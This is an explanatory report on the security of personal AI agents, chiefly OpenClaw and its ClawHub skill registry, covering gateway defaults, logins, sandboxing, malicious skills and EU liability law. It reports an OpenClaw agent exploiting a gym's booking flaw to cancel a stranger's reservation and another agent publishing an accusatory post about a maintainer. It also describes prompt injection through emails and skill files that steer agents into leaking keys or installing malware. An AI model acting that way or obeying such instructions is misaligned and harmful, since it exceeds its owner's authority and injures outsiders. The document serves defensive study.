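Since June, Cursor's documentation has described the approved list and the classifier as best-effort protections, not hard security boundaries, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation.

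Some careful users resented losing the prompts. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's forum from the same month, a user describes having set Cursor to ask before running any command not on an approved list. One of these prompts included a checkbox for automatic review that was already ticked. Accepting that one command switched the user's general setting to automatic review for all later commands. The user wanted the box to be unticked by default.

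## OpenClaw: how the settings of a personal agent spread

OpenClaw works across its owner's email, calendar, files and messaging accounts, whereas coding agents mostly work on one software project at a time. Peter Steinberger, who had earlier used Claude Code for two months without permission prompts, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as an open-source program that people could run on their own computers. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) notes that it can browse the web, shop, read and write files, and send emails for its owner.

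During 2026 the project made it much harder for strangers to message an agent or log in to it, but did far less to limit what the agent could do on its owner's computer.

### From a message to an action

The core of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects the owner's chat apps, a language model and the computer. Suppose an owner sends a Telegram message asking for the total of last month's invoices:

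1. The gateway receives the message and checks whether the sender may use the agent.
2. It passes the message to the language model, along with earlier conversation and notes from the agent's memory.
3. The model asks to use a tool, for example to list a folder or open a file.
4. OpenClaw runs the tool and gives the result to the model, which may ask for another.
5. The model writes an answer, and the gateway sends it back through Telegram.

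According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the tools in step 4 run directly on the owner's computer unless the owner has turned on a sandbox.

The agent can also work without a new message. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that watches a mailbox for security notices and alerts the owner when one concerns a product they use. Anyone who can email that mailbox can put text in front of the model, which is all that prompt injection requires. The check in step 1 doesn't help, because it applies to people who message the agent, not to those whose emails it reads.

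### Sudden fame and a pile of hosting guides

OpenClaw had three earlier names, WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. It attracted wide attention after a post on Hacker News in late January 2026. By January 29 it had more than 85,000 stars on GitHub, most of them added in a single week. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than installations. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of more than 370,000 by August, so almost a quarter of the stars had been added by January 29.

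Prominent people in the industry then endorsed OpenClaw. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, a critical blog post, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling a conference audience that every company needed "an OpenClaw strategy." According to SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026), Steinberger had joined OpenAI by early March, and OpenClaw was expected to stay open and move toward a foundation. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* compared OpenClaw's arrival to those of Linux, the iPhone and ChatGPT.

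OpenClaw also moved from home computers to rented servers, which stay on all day. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists guides added or revised in January alone for running it on Hetzner, Fly.io, Render, Northflank, DigitalOcean, Oracle Cloud, Google Cloud and the Raspberry Pi. Outside contributors wrote several of them. A rented server usually has its own public internet address, so a setting that is harmless behind a home router can be dangerous there.

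### Did the gateway accept outside connections by default?

Guides contradict one another on which network interfaces OpenClaw listens on by default. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist* warns that it listens on all of them, so anyone on the internet can reach it if the firewall allows. A setup tutorial from Datawhale says it listens only on localhost, as MongoDB has done since version 3.6.

For an ordinary installation, the project's own records support the tutorial. The changelog for version 2026.1.21 describes keeping the automatic setting "loopback-first," meaning local before anything else. OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI*, command-line documentation from early 2026, adds that the program blocked any attempt to listen beyond the local machine without a login. A security advisory on GitLab, for a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.9, also describes the default as local-only, as does the current documentation.

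The checklist also wrongly tells readers to look for the gateway on port 3000. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives the default port as 18789, so an owner who ran that test on an exposed machine would probably find nothing and feel reassured. The checklist's main advice, to have the gateway listen only locally, is still sound.

Containers are the one exception to the local-only default. Many people run OpenClaw in a container, a packaged environment with its own internal network. A program that listens only locally inside a container can't receive connections from its owner outside. One of OpenClaw's configuration pages explains this problem and instructs Docker users to widen the setting. *Network exposure* describes what is presumably a later version, in which OpenClaw detects the container and listens on all interfaces unless configured otherwise. Whether a stranger can then reach the gateway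 depends on how the owner has connected the container to the outside. Someone who had used only the container version could honestly report that OpenClaw is open by default.

### How a local gateway ended up open

A gateway that accepted only local connections could still be open to the internet if its owner put a reverse proxy in front of it. A reverse proxy accepts visitors' connections and passes them to another program, and hobbyists often use one to reach a home-made service from elsewhere. When the proxy ran on the same computer as the gateway, every visitor seemed to connect from that computer. OpenClaw trusted local connections more than others, so it could treat a stranger as the owner.

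If the owner had also turned off the login, the stranger needed no password. Neither choice looks reckless alone, since a login seems unnecessary on a program that accepts connections only from its own computer. An owner who checked the network setting would have found it correctly set to local-only. Version 2026.1.24-3 tightened the handling of proxies, and the current gateway rejects connections from a proxy on the same computer until the owner marks that proxy as trusted.

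If an owner publishes a container's port, Docker sends the traffic along a route that the usual firewall rules don't fully cover. The port may therefore still be reachable even if the owner has blocked it in a common firewall program such as UFW. *Network exposure* gives extra rules to block this traffic and a command for checking from outside which ports are open.

Several sets of instructions recommend different settings for different kinds of installation:

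| Instructions | Who can connect | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Datawhale's tutorial | This computer only | Token, required before allowing outside access |
| OpenClaw Hub's checklist | This computer only | New contacts need the owner's approval |
| OpenClaw's Docker note | All interfaces inside the container | Token, password or another accepted login |
| E2B's hosting guide | All interfaces, because the service needs it | Token included in the web address |

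The guide from E2B, a hosting company, has to open the gateway more widely so that its customers can reach it. It does add a login, which is safer than the MongoDB guides that gave only the setting for outside connections. But a token (a long password that programs use) in a web address can end up in browser history or a screenshot. *Network exposure* describes the gateway's shared token as all-or-nothing, meaning that whoever has it can do everything the owner can.

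Internet-wide scans for OpenClaw count installations reachable from the internet, including, as with MongoDB, those that require a login. The number of exposed copies could therefore rise while the number a stranger could control fell. This would be expected if more people rented servers just as the project was making logins compulsory. Scans may also count decoys set up by security researchers, as happened with ComfyUI.

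Such counts are still useful because a login protects the gateway only until someone finds a flaw in it. Every copy that strangers can reach then becomes a possible target.

### Pairing codes and compulsory logins

The first big change came before OpenClaw was famous. In *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the release notes for an early January version, OpenClaw acknowledged that an agent could previously be "open to anyone" if its owner had not listed approved contacts. Telegram bots were a particular worry because strangers could find them by searching and then ask them to read the owner's files.

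From that version on, an agent that received a direct message from an unknown person replied with a pairing code, and the owner had to approve the code before the agent would do anything else. Owners could restore the old behavior only by changing two settings, so a guide that included just one of them would leave the protection on.

Two days later, judging by the version numbers, 2026.1.10 began setting up a login token during installation, even for local-only gateways. Version 2026.1.29 removed the option of running without a login. Three weeks later, 2026.2.19 restored it for people who explicitly asked for it on a local-only gateway, and made OpenClaw generate a token for everyone who had not chosen a login method. OpenClaw's built-in security check warns about the no-login setting on a local gateway and rates it critical on a gateway that others can reach.

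A bug in OpenClaw could accidentally set the gateway's token to "undefined," the word programming languages use for a missing value. Every affected copy would have had the same password, much like the cameras that Mirai took over. Version 2026.1.30 fixed the bug, and the gateway now refuses to start if its token is "undefined," blank or one of the sample passwords from published instructions. Someone who pastes in an example configuration and forgets to change the password now gets an error, whereas a Raspberry Pi used to work with its default password unchanged.

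OpenClaw has also made some old advice harmless. Version 2026.1.29 introduced a setting that let a browser control the agent without the owner first approving that browser. The setting's name contains the word "dangerously," as do the names of many of OpenClaw's riskiest settings. The current version ignores the setting, so a configuration file from an old guide can still contain it without weakening security. A repair command deletes it.

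These changes reached new installations, and existing ones if their owners updated. The February version 2026.2.19 alone lists more than 30 security changes and credits many outsiders by name for reporting flaws. So many fixes suggest that the community was attentive, but also that people had been running software with many weaknesses since the winter.

### What owners wrote on Reddit

The settings in a changelog don't show what owners did with them. Two studies used Reddit to find out more.

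*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) looked for security problems in more than 25,000 posts published on 13 OpenClaw-related forums between January and July 2026. Two language models separately screened each post for relevance, and human readers reviewed the 1,218 that both marked relevant. The readers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern.

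The 162 posts about security don't establish that less than 1 percent of owners cared about it. Owners have no reason to post about security if they never think about it or if they have already set everything up carefully. The posts may come from unusually cautious people, people who had just had a scare, or both.

The number of relevant posts is also uncertain. The researchers checked 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for harm-free sessions, up to about 1.5 percent of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts could have been relevant. That would be about 360 posts, more than twice the number the researchers found. The study is better evidence of what kinds of problems people had than of how common those problems were.

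Some owners had several problems at once. One post described a gateway exposed to outsiders, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text, and too little logging to tell what the agent had done. Akhond and colleagues also examined 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180 that described concrete weaknesses. Across both sources, the problems were mostly poor access control, exposed private data, injected instructions or code, and unsafe execution of commands. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit each one.

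The comments under the 162 posts contained 543 suggested protections, which the researchers sorted into seven types:

- giving the agent only the access it needs
- isolating it from the rest of the computer
- watching what it does
- checking add-ons and other outside code
- looking after passwords and keys
- requiring human approval
- restricting network access

A newcomer who asked about security could find plenty of good advice. In Bicchieri's terms, the comments are evidence of what experienced users thought people ought to do, but they don't show how many people did it. Some members of a forum can recommend isolation for months while most members run the agent on their main computer.

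Ma and colleagues studied everyday use of OpenClaw. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned the agent or two of its earlier names, and narrowed these down to 187,479 first-person accounts. A language model labeled what mattered to each writer, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts and comments that had complete labels and fitted the study's categories.

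Particular concerns were most strongly tied to conditions that people set before the agent began a task: its running costs, access, logs, rules for asking permission and installation method. The language model was not among them. Owners thus wrote about access more as part of the setup than as something to decide for each task. If they also behave that way, the settings in the first guide they follow matter a great deal, because the agent keeps the same access when they later give it riskier work.

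In their posts, people were mostly satisfied with what the agent had delivered but mostly dissatisfied with supervising it. Their dissatisfaction resembles the complaints about permission prompts in coding agents, and it may push owners toward settings that require less supervision. Writers described their concern as met in only 10.7 percent of the posts about exposure to risk. This figure probably understates satisfaction, since few people write about a risk when they are content with how the agent handled it.

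In a test on 50 posts, the first filter missed about a fifth of the first-person accounts. The later labels largely matched human judgments on 400 posts, but the researchers had used the same posts to develop their categories. Neither study checked anyone's actual configuration, so an owner could describe a carefully limited agent on Reddit and run a very different one.

### A stranger's gym reservation

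On August 10, 2026, Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent to its owner, who was fourth on the waiting list at an Australian gym (Willison, 2026, *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*). The agent had found that the gym's booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. The agent then told its owner, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

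The agent seems to have been trying to help its owner, and the gym's faulty system let it do so in a way that harmed a stranger. Nothing in the message points to an attacker, an exposed gateway or a planted instruction. A pairing code or a login would not have prevented the harm. A sandbox that limited only the agent's access to files would not have helped either, because the agent did the damage by sending a request to a website it presumably needed for the task.

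An approval step for actions that affect other people might have prevented the cancellation, but only if the prompt had made clear whose reservation the agent was about to cancel. An owner who saw only a technical request to the gym's website might well have approved it, like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Another agent had caused a different kind of harm earlier in the year. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a small code contribution that was clearly AI-generated. The account that submitted it, which appeared to be an OpenClaw agent, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh responded with an article titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

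Neither the person on the waiting list nor Shambaugh had installed OpenClaw. In the earlier cases too, the harm fell on people other than the owner, and a camera's owner barely noticed the attack on Dyn. An owner's record of harm-free sessions is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the person harmed may not know whose agent was responsible. In the gym case, the owner found out only because the agent mentioned it.

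### Official warnings

In late January the security firm DepthFirst found a flaw that let a malicious website steal an owner's login token and take over the gateway after a single click. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw shortly before it became public on February 3. The local-only default does not reliably prevent this kind of attack, because the owner's browser runs on the same computer as the gateway and can reach it.

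The university also advised turning off automatic downloads for programs that update through NPM, the package service that distributes OpenClaw, and reviewing each package before installing it. This protects against harmful updates like those that affected browser extensions. But someone who turns off automatic downloads and then forgets to review updates will also miss security fixes, which OpenClaw released almost every week in its first months.

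Fortune (2026) asked researchers about OpenClaw in February. One of them, Shea-Blymyer, acknowledged that the project's documentation tried to keep users alert, but said most people were unlikely to understand the technical problems fully. He said that giving such agents more access makes them "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous. Seri, of Zafran Security, doubted that anyone could suppress people's curiosity about OpenClaw, but expected large companies to adopt it slowly.

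Employers may not be able to wait that long. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that agents like OpenClaw were growing popular with developers and IT workers. These workers' computers often give access to an employer's systems, so an experiment at home can put a company at risk, as Disney found with a ComfyUI add-on.

### Version 2.0 and the sandbox

OpenClaw released version 2.0 at the end of August. The announcement, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, calls it the largest update in the project's history, with 933 contributors, 569 of them new. The update began as an attempt to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app.

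Several changes made risky setups harder to create. Pogorelec reports that the installer now stops before making changes if they would create a gateway that others could reach without logging in. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw hides passwords and keys from the chat history and the model, and one-time approvals expire when an automated task changes its behavior. That last rule could matter in a case like the gym's, if an agent approved to watch a waiting list started canceling reservations and OpenClaw recognized the change.

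Hiding a password from the model doesn't protect it from other programs. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, reports that the new password store does not encrypt what it saves. Malware on the same computer may therefore be able to read the passwords.

TechSpot reports that the sandbox remains off by default. According to the README in an August copy of OpenClaw's code, tools in the main session run on the owner's computer unless the owner configures a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) already described the sandbox as optional in January.

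| Setting on an ordinary computer | January 2026 | After version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages from strangers | Accepted until version 2026.1.8, unless the owner listed approved contacts | Most chat apps require a pairing code |
| Network connections | This computer only | This computer only |
| Login | Optional until version 2026.1.29 | Required unless the owner deliberately turns it off |
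| Sandbox | Off | Off |

The project's documents suggest why it left the sandbox off. OpenClaw's *Security* (March 2026) assumes that each gateway has one trusted operator. If only the computer's owner gives orders, there is little reason to protect the computer from those orders. The project also says the sandbox is not a perfect boundary, though it limits the damage "when the model does something dumb."

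The sandbox was probably also left optional for practical reasons. In January it ran tools in Docker containers, so making it compulsory would have given beginners a second program to install when the project was trying to make setup easier. A sandbox also interferes with tasks many owners want an agent to do, such as tidying their real files.

However, the trusted-operator argument doesn't cover messages from other people. A trustworthy owner can receive an email from someone untrustworthy, and the model reads that email as well as the owner's instructions. Pairing codes and logins keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but a sandbox is one of the few protections that still works after the model has followed instructions from an untrusted source. Cursor and Codex turn on their sandboxes by default, which is easier for them because a coding agent can do most of its work inside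 one project folder.

The current version of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative and says owners who keep them are "in good shape." The project also publishes a much stricter "hardened baseline," which blocks the tools for running commands, handling files and automating tasks, and leaves the agent with little more than messaging. Owners are supposed to turn tools back on selectively for agents they trust.

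An owner who does this thoughtfully could end up with a useful and fairly safe agent. But it takes time and some understanding of each tool, and people rarely change defaults even when it takes one click. Version 2.0 has made OpenClaw easier to install for people with less experience, who are the least likely to know that the sandbox exists. Even owners who know about it can set it up incorrectly. In February the project added a warning for owners who had told OpenClaw to run commands in the sandbox but had never turned the sandbox on.

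## ClawHub: who checks the add-ons

OpenClaw users can add abilities to their agents by installing skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. A skill is an add-on that tells the agent how to do a task, such as summarizing videos or sorting email. Because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, a harmful skill can usually reach everything the agent can.

### Why harmless-looking text matters

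Every skill has a file called SKILL.md with plain-language instructions, and some skills also include scripts. The agent starts with a short description of each skill. When a task fits the description, it loads the full instructions and follows them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.5 percent of 31,132 skills had no scripts.

Unlike ordinary software, a skill can do harm through a written instruction alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to summarize the user's SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers) and include them in the reply. The instruction contains no suspicious code, and the agent may already have permission to read the files. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, explains that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in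 the software.

A skill can also leave the harmful step to the user. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, describes a skill whose own file contained no malware, only instructions to download and run a program from another site.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), at first anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, and nobody verified publishers' identities.

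In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing all 2,857 skills then in the registry. It published the results in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), a post written in the voice of a researcher's OpenClaw agent. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

Most of these skills looked professional and offered something popular, such as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube summaries. Others had names easily mistaken for ClawHub's own. The skills' instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was really a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Hobbyists often follow setup guides that begin by installing something else, so this request would hardly have seemed strange.

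On February 16, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, after ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled, but the share of skills that were malicious had fallen from about 12 percent to under 8 percent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that another security company, Antiy, had already attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5. One account had published 677 of them.

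Other researchers reported much smaller numbers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an old copy of the registry. That figure includes duplicates republished under new names, but the researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

The totals depend heavily on how much proof researchers require and how many copies a few attackers upload. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.6 percent were used to deliver malware, which it attributes to a few large campaigns. None of these counts measures how many people installed the skills and lost something.

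### What ClawHub did about it

Around February 2 or 3, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. Under the early rules, ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three people had reported it, and moderators could then restore it, delete it or ban the publisher. Reporting helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

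On February 7, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, ClawHub began sending new skills to VirusTotal for automated scanning, in which a language model examined the instructions and any scripts. OpenClaw said ClawHub would automatically approve skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would also rescan every active skill daily, in case a harmless one had changed.

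OpenClaw admitted that VirusTotal scanning was "not a silver bullet," because a harmful instruction in plain language doesn't match any virus signature. *MalSkills* (2026) used a new detector on about 150,000 skills from seven registries. A review of the 620 it flagged confirmed that 400 were malicious, including some on ClawHub, which was already using VirusTotal.

By mid-April, ClawHub also had its own reviewer, ClawScan, which uses a language model to check whether a skill's behavior matches its stated purpose. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) records a verdict from April 16 on a skill for auditing OpenClaw's security. ClawScan rated the skill benign but recommended running it on a test machine if users were unsure.

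OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes further rules in place by June. Staff could hide a publisher's skills during a review, and banned publishers could appeal. A company could also ask staff to decide who was entitled to a name, which gave it a way to challenge impostors.

ClawHub did less to check publishers before they uploaded anything. The one-week rule slows down an attacker who needs a new account immediately, but not one who registers in advance. Liu and colleagues examined accounts that published skills on two other marketplaces and found that even the newest was seven days old. A digital signature would be a stronger check because it could show who published a skill and whether anyone had altered it since. As of May 31, signatures were only a proposal, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

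The set of scanners kept changing. In July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed results from VirusTotal, ClawScan and Nvidia's SkillSpector. By November, OpenClaw listed A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, instead of VirusTotal.

The November version gives each skill a status, such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and a risk level that reflects how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes posts for its owner might get "Review" and a medium risk level even if nothing is wrong with it.

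### Why the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware. Static analysis searches code and text for risky patterns, such as a command that deletes files. SkillSpector checks whether a skill's instructions give the agent too much power or fail to disclose what they do.

At least one scanner flagged 52.8 percent of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69 percent. ClawScan, which combined their results with other information, classified 37.8 percent of the skills as suspicious and 0.3 percent as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8 percent of the malicious skills and SkillSpector only 6.8 percent. Among the suspicious skills, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3 percent and VirusTotal 12.7 percent.

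"Suspicious" here means someone should look at the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but also accepted commands through Telegram without clearly limiting who could send them.

Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry needs several scanners because each one checks for a different kind of problem. This explains why the scanners disagree, but it doesn't show that any of them is right. ClawScan's verdicts can't settle which is right either, since they also come from a language model.

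### Growth without reviewers

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested the scanners against human judgment as part of a wider study of ClawHub. They copied the registry on March 20, June 22 and July 14. Only part of the March copy survived, so they reconstructed the rest from an archive and the creation dates of skills still listed in June.

ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in the 91 days between the first two copies, about 350 a day. It had 68,096 by mid-July, so net growth had slowed to about 130 a day.

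The experts who labeled skills for Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that pace, one person would need 8 to 16 years of full-time work to check every skill listed in June once.

ClawHub's users left little sign of having checked its skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86 percent of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72 percent had any comments. Some people may have read a skill carefully without leaving a star or comment, but later users could not benefit from what they learned. Independent checking became harder during the study, when ClawHub stopped displaying comment text and a public archive of the skill files became inaccessible.

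Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running commands, reading files or using passwords. Of the 64,324 skills whose text they could read, 85.06 percent had at least one sign. The most common were running commands (58 percent) and using the network (57 percent).

These figures come from matching words and patterns, a method nobody has yet tested against human labels. Even a web address could count as a sign of network access. Many useful skills also need network access, so the 85 percent figure is not an estimate of how many are dangerous. It does show that thousands of skills with no visible feedback mention actions that could do real damage if the instructions were wrong or malicious.

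### How many problems did the scanners catch?

Xiong and Zhang compared VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. All three gave a clear result for 61,990 skills, but they disagreed on 23,702 of them (38 percent). To find out which scanner was right more often, the researchers needed people to judge some of the skills.

One measure they used is sensitivity, the share of real problems that a scanner catches. Suppose experts read 100 skills and decide that 40 need a closer look. A scanner flags 30 skills, including 24 of those 40. Its sensitivity is 24/40, or 60 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that the experts agree with, is 24/30, or 80 percent. A scanner that flagged every skill would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, so both numbers matter.

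Two annotators with software security experience read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They discussed their disagreements and flagged 69 skills. The rates below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the researchers drew the sample.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% |

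The annotators flagged a skill when they found a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, that deserved human review. A flagged skill was not necessarily malicious, so VirusTotal's low score doesn't show that it misses three-quarters of malware.

The 276 eligible skills were also less than half a percent of those with results from all three scanners. Each had to match a complete copy in the March archive, so anything published or updated later was excluded. The rates may be quite different for newer skills.

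The published rates imply that people would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills, and that all three scanners missed the same 37 or so of those. Acting on a flag from any scanner would therefore have caught about 65 percent of the problems, only slightly more than the 61 percent caught by the language model alone. This weakens the case for adding more scanners of the same kinds, at least for the concerns these annotators had in mind. A malware scanner may still be worth using to catch the rarer skills that contain malware.

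### How many skills are dangerous?

Liu and colleagues did an independent count of skills they collected from two other marketplaces in December 2025. Their software found at least one weakness in 26.1 percent of 31,132 skills. About half of the flagged skills had only minor problems, such as installing another package without specifying the version. In a test against expert judgments of 200 skills, the software caught 82.5 percent of those the experts said had a weakness.

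They classified 5.2 percent of all skills as high severity and considered these likely to be malicious. But when they manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. The 5.2 percent therefore probably includes many skills whose authors were careless rather than malicious.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) used a stricter standard and counted only skills whose malicious behavior the researchers had confirmed.

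| What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of privileged access | 85.06% of 64,324 | Xiong and Zhang |
| Automated verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% of 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
| At least one weakness | 26.1% of 31,132 | Liu and colleagues |
| Automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% of 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
| Confirmed malicious behavior | 0.16% of 98,380 | *Do Not Mention This to the User* |

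The studies cover different registries and months, but much of the gap between their results comes from what they counted. For someone choosing a skill, carelessness is a much more common problem than malice. Scanners may also have caught some malicious skills before the researchers made their copies, so the last two rows don't show how many attackers tried.

### Are popular skills safer?

Liu and colleagues found weaknesses in 35.2 percent of skills from code repositories with more than 100 stars, compared with 46.1 percent of skills from less popular repositories. This gives some support to the common assumption that a popular add-on must be safe because someone would have noticed a problem. Both rates are higher than the study's overall 26.1 percent, so they evidently come from a riskier subset of skills. A repository can also earn its stars for software other than the skills.

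Even so, more than a third of the popular group had a weakness. One backup skill with 2,847 downloads secretly sent users' login details to an outside server. Skills updated in the past 90 days were about as likely to have a weakness as the rest.

Attackers can also fake popularity. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the people behind ClawHavoc inflated download counts and ratings so their skills would appear above legitimate ones. A high rating had not protected users of browser extensions from a harmful update either.

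Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads, stars and five other features could predict which skills listed in June would still be there in July. None was a consistent predictor. Skills with more downloads were more likely to remain overall, but less likely to remain among those created by March 20. Remaining in the registry is a poor measure of safety, since authors can withdraw good skills. But the reversal shows that a score based on downloads could mislead people as the registry changes.

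Popularity may be more useful for deciding what to check first. The most popular tenth of skills accounted for 46.93 percent of downloads. One person spending 15 to 30 minutes on each skill could review that tenth in roughly 1,600 to 3,300 hours. If reviewers started with the most popular skills, an attacker who inflated a skill's downloads would only get it reviewed sooner. Reviewers would still need to check each update.

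Xiong and Zhang propose a similar queue, in which reviewers would use scanners and other signals to help decide which skills to check first, once researchers have tested how well those signals work. They don't want ClawHub to block skills automatically based on these signals. They also want ClawHub to treat a skill it couldn't read as unresolved, not clean, and to retest its scanners as the mix of skills changes.

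Koc and colleagues recommend running skills in a sandbox to see what they do, but acknowledge that this would be expensive for a whole registry. They would also limit what the agent itself may do, because the same instructions can be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another.

ClawHub already follows some of this advice. It labels unfinished audits "Pending" and failed ones "Error", so people don't mistake either for a "Pass". Xiong and Zhang also recommend showing which version of a skill was reviewed, when, and whether a person or a program did it. As of November, all three parts of ClawHub's audit page were automated, so an owner who sees "Pass" can't tell whether anyone has read the skill.

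## Who answers for a personal agent in law

Suppose a hobbyist who builds websites on the side runs OpenClaw, a free agent, at home with a language model from a large company. The hobbyist adds a folder-tidying skill that a stranger posted on ClawHub. One night the agent follows a bad instruction in the skill and either deletes the website files of a client, a small bakery, or sends the bakery's customer list to an unknown server.

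The bakery could try to recover its loss from the hobbyist, the volunteers who maintain the agent, the skill's author, the registry or the model provider. Its chances depend on which country's law applies and which of these parties were acting commercially.

### What Europe's new product law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to pay for damage from a defective product even if nobody proves they were careless. It covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, so no court can have applied it yet. A correction in May 2026 added products released on December 9 itself, which the original wording left out.

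The definition of a product now includes software. According to an explanatory passage in the directive, reproduced by Lexaris, it doesn't matter whether the software runs on the user's device or as an online service. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Both OpenClaw and the model behind it could therefore be products.

The directive gives the bakery limited help. Only a natural person can claim, so the bakery cannot if it is a company. The directive covers deleted or corrupted data only if they are not for professional use, which excludes business files even if the baker is self-employed. It does not list data leaks as a type of damage.

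A private client would have a stronger claim. If the agent deleted a couple's wedding photos, the couple could claim the cost of recovering them, plus compensation for distress where national law allows it. But a manufacturer might argue that the hobbyist was using the photos for paid work, since the text doesn't specify whose use counts.

The leaked customer list falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by unlawful handling of their personal data. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but a hobbyist who holds a client's customer list for paid work can't rely on that exemption. The customers would probably complain first to the bakery, the only party they know. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation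 in summer 2026.

### The owner

The bakery's simplest claim is against the hobbyist, with whom it has a contract. National contract law and rules on carelessness still apply alongside the directive.

A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable person would have done, so the community's habits matter. The hobbyist could point out that OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default and that other owners leave it off too. An American court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable precautions.

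German judges accepted that Wi-Fi owners had done enough by keeping the preset key, but that key protected the network. It would be harder to defend leaving an agent's sandbox off just because that was the default.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving AI agents.

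### The volunteers and their foundation

The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A price of zero is not enough, because a company can give software away as part of its business. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of software and connected devices, gives several signs of commercial activity:

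- charging for the software, or charging more than cost for support
- using the software as a platform for selling other services
- requiring personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility
- accepting donations above the project's costs in order to make a profit

These tests come from the Cyber Resilience Act, but courts may find them useful when applying the directive too. The IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial under the directive.

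Under the Act, regular releases or financial support from a manufacturer don't by themselves make a free project commercial. People who contribute code to a free project they aren't responsible for have no duties. The volunteers in the example are therefore probably safe under both laws, and the couple with the lost photos can't recover anything from them under the directive.

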